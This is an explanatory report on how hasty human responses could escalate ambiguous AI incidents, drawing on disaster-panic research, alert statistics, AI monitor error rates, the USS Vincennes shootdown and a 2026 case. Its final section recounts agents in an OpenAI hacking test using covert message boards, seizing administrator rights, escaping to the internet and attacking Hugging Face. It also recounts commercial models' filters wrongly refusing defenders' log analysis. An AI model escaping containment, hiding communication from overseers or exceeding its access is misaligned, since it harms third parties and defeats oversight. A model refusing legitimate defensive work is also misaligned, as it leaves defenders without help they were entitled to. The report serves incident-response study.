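# How Human Panic Responses Could Escalate an Ambiguous AI Incident

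## What an ambiguous AI incident is, and what research says about panic

An ambiguous AI incident is unexpected behaviour in or around an AI system that has several plausible causes when people must decide what to do. Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to process invoices for a few hundred business customers. At 2:10 one morning, a monitoring tool raises an alert because the agent has spent twenty minutes sending requests to an internet address that appears nowhere in its instructions. The cause could be a bug in the code that retries failed connections, a setting that someone changed the day before, an outside attacker who hid commands in an invoice, a customer misusing the agent, or the model pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. The first log entries may look the same in all five cases, although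 an attack probably needs an immediate response and a bug can be patched in the morning.

Real firms face the same uncertainty. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an attack to the police before it knew that models from the AI developer OpenAI were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

Loss of control is a much narrower category. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which limits the term to general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The invoice agent might be an early sign of that, or somebody might have mistyped an address. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found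 that they differ over how capable the system has to be and whether people could ever regain control. They warn that without a usable definition, people may raise false alarms over lesser events and also miss early warnings. Their own scale runs from "deviation", which covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, to human extinction. Nobody can place the invoice agent incident on that scale at ten past two, because its cause and severity are still uncertain.

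The incident then unfolds in stages, starting with a signal, in this case the alert. Someone forms an explanation of it. Someone may then check the explanation, for instance by reading the record of recent changes, telephoning the customer or running a copy of the agent in isolation. Next comes a reaction, which could be anything from closing the alert to disconnecting every customer, and other people respond to that reaction. Customers whose invoices have stopped may ask questions, a competitor may switch off a similar agent to be safe, and a government office may take the two shutdowns as evidence of an attack. Each response is a new signal for somebody else, so the stages can repeat with more parties involved. An incident can escalate this way even if the original fault was trivial, becoming more severe, drawing in more people or leading them to take more forceful action.

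Gruetzemacher uses a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, which follows standard practice for handling computer security incidents. He leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that response should still work when both work badly. This is hard to reconcile with his recommendation of different responses for different causes. For accidental loss of control he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, but for a system that deliberately resists control he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. Responders need a view of the cause to choose between these, and without verification they would be guessing.

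### Who decides, and what they can see

In the example, the engineer on call makes the first decision. She can see the alert, the traffic and the latest code changes, but not what the customer intended or whether other companies have the same problem. She can probably stop the agent. How seriously she should take each possible cause depends partly on its base rate (the share of such alerts it causes), which she may not know.

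Executives work from her summary. They know the contracts and the cost of an outage, and they have the authority to disconnect every customer or make a public statement. A regulator mostly learns what the company chooses or is required to report. Security officials in a cyber agency or an intelligence service may know of similar intrusions elsewhere and of foreign states with a motive. That knowledge could help them recognise a real attack, but it could also make them more likely to mistake a faulty retry loop for one.

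The people with the widest powers therefore tend to have the least direct view of an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited validation by outsiders. It also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A government official who had to decide quickly would be relying on the account of the company whose product is in question, with no agreed level of evidence to wait for.

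### What disaster research found about panic

Sociologists have studied panic for decades, mostly in fires, floods and other physical disasters, and have found much less of it than people might expect from films and news reports.

In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center (now at the University of Delaware), distinguishes two meanings of "panic". The older is extreme and groundless fear, which he traces to the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly inspire sudden terror where no threat existed. The other is flight in which people drop even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. Terrified people don't always run, so evidence that people were afraid doesn't show that they fled. Flight also seems to require some hope of escape. People in a sunken submarine do not panic in this sense, because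 they see no way out.

*Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, a chapter on disaster preparedness, lists four conditions that must usually coincide before people panic: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes appear to be closing fast, flight seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Only the last might apply to an engineer reading a log at night.

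Some well-known panics were also far smaller than their reputation. The standard example is the American radio play about an invasion from Mars, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril studied in a 1940 book. Quarantelli points out that, even by Cantril's own figures, only about 12 per cent of the audience even partly believed the broadcast was news, and that the stories of people fleeing wildly came from newspapers, not the survey. Decades later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. When researchers surveyed the audience systematically, they found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

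Those audiences were in no danger, but *Panic* (Clarke, 2002), an article for a general readership, collects cases in which people were. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Roughly 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff began asking them to leave. Most queued calmly at two side exits, and the screaming and pushing started only when smoke and flames entered the room. Drawing on research by the sociologist Norris Johnson, Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. Two years later, 11 people died in a crush outside a Who concert in Cincinnati. About 25 people had fallen near the doors, and those beside them tried to form a protective cordon, but people farther back kept pressing forward because they did not know that anyone had fallen.

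In both disasters, the problem was what people did not know, though their behaviour can look like panic from a distance. Clarke also quotes a letter in which Quarantelli wrote that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of anything resembling panic. Later work mostly agrees. Mawson (2005) describes mass panic as uncommon and mutual aid as the main response to threat. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, also question the concept itself, because observers tend to call behaviour panic afterwards, once they know what the danger was, while the people there had to act on very little information.

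The evidence that panic is rare has limits. Clarke concedes that no statistics show it, because nobody has done a full survey of disasters. A strict definition of panic also keeps the count low, and Quarantelli doubted whether the word should survive as a technical term. Drury and colleagues accept that people in some evacuations look after themselves and fail to coordinate. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of social psychology studies, reports that solidarity after a disaster usually lasts a few weeks and does not appear everywhere.

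Some research does support the idea of panic. In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, participants under high stress kept colliding even though they lost points for each collision. Crowd density reached five people per square metre, which exceeds safety standards, but stayed below two without the stress. The stakes were only points in a game, so the experiment is better evidence of how pressure changes a crowd's movement than of how often real crowds behave this way. *The manifestation and causes of public panic*, a study of the first months of COVID-19 in China, treats public panic as a fact. It describes how people from Wuhan were feared as possible carriers while accurate official information was arriving late. This kind of panic consists of fear and suspicion, which studies of crowds leaving burning buildings do not count.

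The closest parallel to an ambiguous AI incident is a false alarm, a warning of a danger that is not there. *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019* (Barr, Drury and Choudhury, 2022) reports 126 false alarms in crowded places, found by searching a decade of British news. Groups of people ran in 26 of them. The running injured 19 people, 16 of them in a single incident on Oxford Street in London in November 2017. The count depends on what newspapers chose to cover, and the written reports described more screaming and trampling than videos of the same events showed. In Turin in June 2017, three people died and more than a thousand were injured when a crowd fled after mistaking the sound of pepper spray for gunfire.

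The Oxford Street alarm seems to have begun with a noisy altercation between two men at an underground station. *Explaining a collective false alarm* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 39 people who were there. Recent terrorist attacks had made them quicker to take an ambiguous noise for a threat. Many had also seen other people running or looking frightened and inferred there must be something to run from. This inference was reasonable, though the evidence was poor, and we don't need a theory of hysteria to explain it. An AI company that switches off its agents because a competitor has just done so would be reasoning in the same way.

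Barr and colleagues note, however, that research on public warnings has mostly dealt with the opposite error, the miss, in which people overlook or dismiss a real danger. People ignore fire alarms, and on 11 September 2001 some who saw falling debris mistook it at first for something harmless. If that pattern carries over to AI incidents, an engineer is more likely to dismiss an alert than to respond by shutting everything down.

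### Officials and the fear of panic

Nearly all of that evidence concerns the public, but employees, managers and officials make most of the decisions about an AI incident, and disaster researchers have studied them less. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) observes that people attribute panic almost exclusively to the general public, and proposes that the people in charge may also fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. The term "elite panic" now usually means harmful overreaction by officials or managers, often out of fear of how the public will behave.

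That fear has led companies and governments to withhold information. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Clarke, representatives of the utility failed to tell residents, and even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". After the radiation leak at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, and gave possible panic as the reason. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026) write in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* that the delay endangered residents and that the government apologised for it in May.

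The other result is the use of force. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, news reports greatly exaggerated looting and violence and eventually described the city as a war zone. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006), in *Metaphors Matter*, argue that these stories led officials to adopt "unproductive and outright harmful response strategies". They called their analysis preliminary and wrote that nobody yet knew for certain what had happened in the city. Drury and colleagues go further and link the coercive response to many additional deaths. Officials can also overreact to a disease. An opinion article in Reason, *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't*, blames governments rather than the public for the destructive overreactions to the H1N1 outbreak, and cites the Egyptian government's order to slaughter pigs.

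The evidence for elite panic among officials is weaker than the evidence that crowds seldom panic. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues screened 859 sources on how beliefs about public behaviour shape emergency decisions, and only 21 met their criteria. Fourteen of the 21 discuss the belief that the public will panic. But 13 are theoretical or conceptual papers, and only one study compared the response strategies preferred by people who hold such beliefs with those preferred by people who do not. Clarke and Chess called their own argument "evocative, not definitive", and a summary of their project on the 2001 anthrax attacks, START's *Effective Organizational Communication During Crises*, lists elite panic as a concept that needs more research. An official who cites public panic may also be protecting a reputation, and the two motives can rarely be told apart in case histories. The cases do establish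 that people in authority have withheld urgent information and misdirected help, whatever they felt at the time.

For AI incidents, then, it is useful to define panic by conduct, as a hasty, poorly checked action that someone takes under fear and time pressure, whether or not anyone flees or looks frightened. In this sense, an executive who looks calm while signing an order at three in the morning based on one phone call has panicked.

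The company running the invoice agent could respond badly in four ways. It overreacts if it disconnects every customer for a week when the cause is a mistyped setting. It acts against the wrong target if it reports a customer to the police when a stranger had taken over that customer's account, which is a mistake even if the measure is proportionate. It conceals the incident if it tells customers that the service is down for maintenance, and the customer whose invoices carry the hidden commands then keeps sending them. It underreacts if it closes the alert as a known bug while an attacker copies the files.

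One incident can contain several of these. A company may ignore an alert for days, overreact once a journalist calls, and then hide how long it waited. Underreaction is not panic under any definition, but the report has to cover it because the remedies for underreaction and overreaction conflict. A rule that makes the engineer wait for more evidence protects against a needless shutdown, but it would not have helped the guests at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, who needed to leave sooner.

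## How a real anomaly gets the wrong explanation

At ten past two, the engineer looking at the invoice agent's alert has to estimate the probability that something dangerous is happening, then decide whether it is high enough to justify stopping the agent. Fear and tiredness can distort both judgements. She could also get them badly wrong with a clear head, because the probabilities of rare events are not intuitive.

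### What one alert is worth

Suppose that 1 agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 95 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Only about 0.94 per cent of flagged runs are then dangerous, though it is easy to mistake the 95 per cent detection rate for that figure. In a million runs, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 dangerous runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 95 of the 10,094 flagged runs are dangerous.

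This is Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the strength of the evidence. The calculation is quickest in odds. The odds of danger after the alert equal the odds before it, here 1 to 9,999, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the alert goes off in a dangerous run than in a harmless one. The ratio here is 95 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 95, so the odds after the alert are 95 to 9,999.

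If a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the run, the odds rise by another factor of 95, to 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of about 47 per cent. This holds only if the two monitors make their errors independently, so that a harmless run that triggers one is no more likely than any other harmless run to trigger the other. If both react to unfamiliar internet addresses, one mistyped address will trigger both. The second alert then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability stays at about 0.94 per cent. In a milder case, where the second monitor flags half of the harmless runs that the first one flagged, the probability rises only to about 1.8 per cent. The engineer has to know what each monitor reacts to, because the number of alerts is the same in all these cases.

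She also needs the base rate, and a wrong guess can change the answer greatly. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, a single flag means the run has about an 8.7 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Two engineers who agree on how good the monitor is could still differ ninetyfold in their estimates of the danger.

The independence of evidence also matters for official warning schemes. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose warning levels from 0 to 5, based on seven indicators that include deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. One sign of level 4 is that three or more indicators converge in a single case. That would be strong evidence if the indicators had separate causes. But an attacker's command hidden in one invoice could make an agent seek extra permissions,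 copy data and conceal what it had done. An analyst could then count three indicators that all came from the same attack.

### Error rates of real monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which a separate model checks risky actions before they run. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the monitor blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. In a small sample of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed 17 per cent. Assuming 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 2 per cent of blocked actions would be dangerous at these rates.

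The monitor works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and removes about 95 per cent of the false flags, even though it reads the same input and so is not strictly independent of the filter. Careful rereading helps when the error came from haste, but it would not correct an error caused by a misleading log.

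Results depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, describes a separate stress test of the same monitor on 253 actions. The monitor wrongly blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable actions and missed 81 per cent of the unacceptable ones. More than half of the actions were unacceptable, which nobody would expect in ordinary use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks in general contain far more misuse than real traffic does. A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore much higher in a benchmark than in service, where most flagged traffic is harmless. The same paper notes that in practice developers set a monitor's sensitivity by how many flags their staff can review.

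Staff can review very few of the transcripts that monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand on its most-used internal platform. This comes to roughly 100,000 flags a week, of which people read about 50 after automated filtering. When the company searched for past incidents, it scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Because that result counts models rather than transcripts, it doesn't give the exact share of flags that were correct, but nearly all of them must have been false alarms.

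### How sure is sure enough

An alert that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability that the run is dangerous, *F* the cost of acting when nothing was wrong, and *M* the cost of a miss. If the engineer acts, her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she does nothing, it is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the threshold for shutting down is a probability of 1 per cent. One flag raises the probability to 0.94 per cent, just below the threshold, and two independent flags raise it well above.

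At that threshold, 99 shutdowns in 100 would be needless, and the policy would still be right. Anyone who judged it afterwards by counting needless shutdowns would probably call it panic. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst loss of control scenario should make governments treat the risk as a security priority. By the same formula, anyone who accepts 5 per cent as a threshold for action is implicitly assuming that a miss would be at least 19 times as bad as the wasted effort.

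The threshold is lower for less disruptive steps. Pausing one run for ten minutes might do a twentieth as much harm as the shutdown. If the pause would prevent the whole loss, its threshold is about 0.05 per cent, so a single flag is far more than enough to justify it. Even if it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. A reversible pause also gives the engineer time to collect better evidence, a benefit the formula leaves out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a step of this kind, in which a classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A graded shutdown extends this approach by requiring more evidence for each more disruptive step.

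The threshold so far leaves out the harm that many actions do even when the danger is real. Disconnecting every customer, for example, stops their payments whether or not an attacker is in the system. If the action causes harm *H* in both cases, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F* + *H*, and the threshold becomes (*F* + *H*)/(*F* + *M*). With *M* still at 99*F*, a harm of 10*F* raises the threshold from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. A harm of 50*F* raises it to 51 per cent, at which point even two independent flags are not enough. Once *H* is as large as *M*, no amount of evidence makes the action worthwhile, which is why errors in nuclear warning are a special case.

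The formula also assumes that the person deciding weighs everyone's losses. An engineer who causes an outage will soon face complaints, while the harm from a missed problem may fall on customers she never meets, so her threshold for acting may be too high. A security official who expects to be blamed for a missed attack has the opposite incentive.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, mistook an airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. The airliner was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

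Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his team could compare the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system. The resulting report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), shows that the crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and it had just turned so sharply to bring a working gun to bear that equipment fell over in the control room. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

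The radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off, and an operator entered it as unknown and assumed hostile. About three minutes later the identification supervisor saw, only once, a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The device that read these codes had to be adjusted by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He had left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator attached that label to the airliner's symbol on the large screen.

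The crew did try to check whether the aircraft was commercial. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short account by the director of the Navy's history office, an officer had a sailor look for the flight in the timetable, but the sailor did not find it. The room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was 27 minutes late. Another man jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

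The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. Operators read it as a number on a small display at their consoles, and according to the recordings that number rose throughout the flight. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft included the correct altitude, first 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. But when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer coordinating tactical information began to report that it was descending. He repeated this whenever there was a gap in the talk on the circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on as fact, although the correct altitude was on the console in front of him. He later said of the men who had made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

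The ship's written report later that day still described a diving fighter:

| | Ship's report | Aegis recordings near the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | Military code linked to F-14s | Only the ordinary code that airliners use |

The figure of 7,800 feet that one supervisor remembered was real, but the inquiry traced it to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

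Some of the captain's other reasons for firing were weak evidence by Bayes' rule, because they were also to be expected from an airliner. The aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. An attacker would probably have kept silent, but so would a busy airline pilot, and the inquiry thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequency. Cox notes that the ship sent no warnings on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. The ship had also detected no signal from a fighter's radar. When the aircraft came within 20 miles, the distance at which Rogers had said he would fire, he waited because there was no such signal. He later listed its absence among his reasons for firing, remarking that an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

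Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. Drawing on their advice, the inquiry suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit "a preconceived scenario". It called this "scenario fulfillment". A person who has settled on an explanation interprets later information as confirming it, and stress and lack of time make them less likely to look again.

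*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) shows how contested this diagnosis was. Five psychologists told a congressional panel that the errors were predictable failings of judgement under intense stress, but they had only read the inquiry's report. The medical specialists, who had spent three days with the crew, called it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate consoles would all share the same distortion. Rogers, who later published this passage, had an obvious interest in quoting it.

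The rival explanation is a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474 and then changed it to 4131, and 4474 went to a distant American jet that was descending towards its carrier. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The recordings give this some support, because they show an operator briefly calling up 4474 when that jet was flying at 448 knots. But the inquiry ruled out one kind of track confusion, and Roberts doubts that anyone will ever settle the question.

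Under either explanation, the reports of a descent may not have been independent. If the numbers were mixed up, several operators were looking at the wrong aircraft. If the petty officer misread his display, others may have repeated what they heard him shout. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that three other men supported the petty officer's claim but that it was not clear they had reached it independently. The four reports seemed like strong confirmation but may have been little better evidence than a single report.

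The captain of the frigate USS Sides could have offered an independent opinion. He saw the same aircraft climbing steadily with no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his. The radar data was correct, but he was wrong to assume that the crew was using it.

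Crowe and General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, also differed on whether the false report of a descent decided the outcome. Crowe thought it probably did not, because an unidentified aircraft from that airfield would have remained suspect "until proved otherwise". Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe's position amounts to a very low threshold for firing. If losing an airliner and losing a ship's company are about equally bad, the formula puts the threshold near 50 per cent, so a lack of proof that the aircraft is harmless is not enough to justify firing.

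The inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told. He had known of the threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and less than a minute of that remained when the aircraft came within ten miles. But checking a console takes only a second or two, and Crist wanted to censure the adviser for not doing so. The ship's own actions had also created some of the pressure. It had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, after a helicopter reported coming under fire, and other officers in the area thought Rogers had got into the situation by being too aggressive.

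The wrong explanation then reached the public. Crowe first announced that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry corrected both points.

### Experiments on human checking

The Vincennes is a single wartime case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger controlled study, with nobody in danger, of how well people check an AI agent's actions. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

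Testers refused the dangerous command in only 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had let through. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate did not change.

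Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the monitor the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Tiredness could also explain part of the decline. But the company's usage data show a similar pattern. Users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission, and 62 per cent of users have at some time switched off the requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do the most damage. However, they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they seem to read questions that are rare and have some substance.

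These results complicate the usual advice to keep a human in charge of the final decision. The adviser on the Vincennes and most of the testers would have done better to trust the machine. But trusting an automated warning is a mistake in other conditions, especially when the feared event is so rare that most warnings are false. A person who knows only that a monitor is "95 per cent accurate" can't tell whether to trust its warnings.

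Little comparable evidence exists about the professionals who review flags inside AI companies. Outsiders have tested the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers. They recommend planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' live X-ray feeds.

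### When warnings are usually false

Each of those routine requests for permission was in effect a small false alarm, and the testers may have learned to treat the next one the same way. Research on tornado warnings has tested this idea. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a statistical model of US tornado casualties from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes caused more casualties in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, meaning no tornado followed. Kevin Simmons told the Christian Science Monitor that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average rate of false alarms than in one with a below-average rate.

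Earlier research mostly failed to find this effect, as the paper acknowledges, even though theory and common sense predict it. The study measured casualties, not behaviour, so it can't show directly that people heard a warning and ignored it. It is reasonable to treat the effect as real for tornadoes, but its size in other settings is unknown. Engineers receive many alerts a night, whereas a household may go years between tornado warnings.

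Forecasters have responded by demanding more evidence before they warn. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and leave people less time to take cover. Simmons attributes this to the higher threshold, not to a change in skill. Anthropic's two-stage monitor has the same trade-off. Adding the slower stage cuts false flags from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but raises misses on the 52 real cases from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

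If false alarms do weaken the response to later warnings, then *F* in the formula is larger than the harm from the outage, because a needless shutdown also makes people less likely to obey the next justified one. The threshold for drastic steps should therefore be somewhat higher than it would be if only the immediate harm counted. A pause that no customer notices does little of this additional harm.

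Raising thresholds will not help much if a real incident sets off thousands of correct flags at once. Pistillo and colleagues work through a case in which one incident produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, the last flag would wait nearly two years. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the easiest way is to spend less time on each flag.

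## The 2026 AI test escapes: how warnings were read and passed on

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI staff read the warnings they had, looked into them and mostly let the work go on. In July, AI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment and broke into outside systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face. OpenAI connected that break-in with its own alerts on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents on the internet without permission.

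The dates come mainly from a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

### From the first sighting to the restart

In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work in isolation left notes for one another. The team also saw several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. The agents kept using the board in June.

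According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed their concerns to top executives months before the escapes, and the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces staff complaints about security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. General complaints are weaker evidence than a sighting, since people at companies with good security complain about it too. The executives' reported answer is more telling, because it shows that the release schedule was pushing them to test faster.

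OpenAI's staff may also have dealt with a similar case earlier. Outside researchers found that the company's agents had been posting messages to one another on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down, apparently without telling anyone outside the company. The timing is consistent with that, but the runs might have ended on their own.

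On Saturday 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, these responders had found the right source, but they misjudged how much it mattered. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no employee's reasoning. One possible explanation comes from Bayes' rule. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour for a model in a hacking test, so an alert about it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The message board should have counted for much more, because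 nobody had designed the test to produce one.

Stopping the run would also have done little harm. Suppose that a needless stop wastes a day of testing and that a break-in at another company is 50 times as bad. If stopping is certain to prevent the break-in, the threshold from the earlier formula is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Stopping this run might not have prevented it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that began in July. If stopping prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5), about 17 per cent. The probability that the threat was real seems higher than even that, because the agents had just been found on an unauthorised route through the company's network, though this is easier to judge in hindsight. The agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before the alert, but responders apparently did not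 discover this until 5 July.

OpenAI discovered the compromise because of an outage. Late on 4 July, a US national holiday, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it stopped working. An alert the next day brought in responders, who found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days they rebuilt it with tighter settings. They reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

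The flaw was real and was quickly repaired, but during training the models had increasingly learned to look for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI's reconstruction lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, before the tests resumed. In the next run the models again looked for ways around their restrictions, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Staff had explained the incident as a software fault. If their explanation had also covered the models' behaviour, they would have had a reason not to resume the tests.

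OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages meant, although a team had seen some of this activity in late May. On-call responders had also found the board on 27 June, but that knowledge did not reach the next security response, eight days later. This may have been partly because nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. The technical report says such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety incident and security incident, and its remedies include a clearer rule about who may decide to pause a run.

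### Hugging Face's investigation

The attack on Hugging Face took place on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. OpenAI did not notice, but Hugging Face detected the attack within a few days, when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts linked several of them.

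Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends too, though OpenAI doesn't say whether thin staffing played a part.

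To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first turned to commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters wrongly blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis they estimated would usually take days. The refusals probably didn't delay them much, but would have delayed a company without suitable hardware for longer. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

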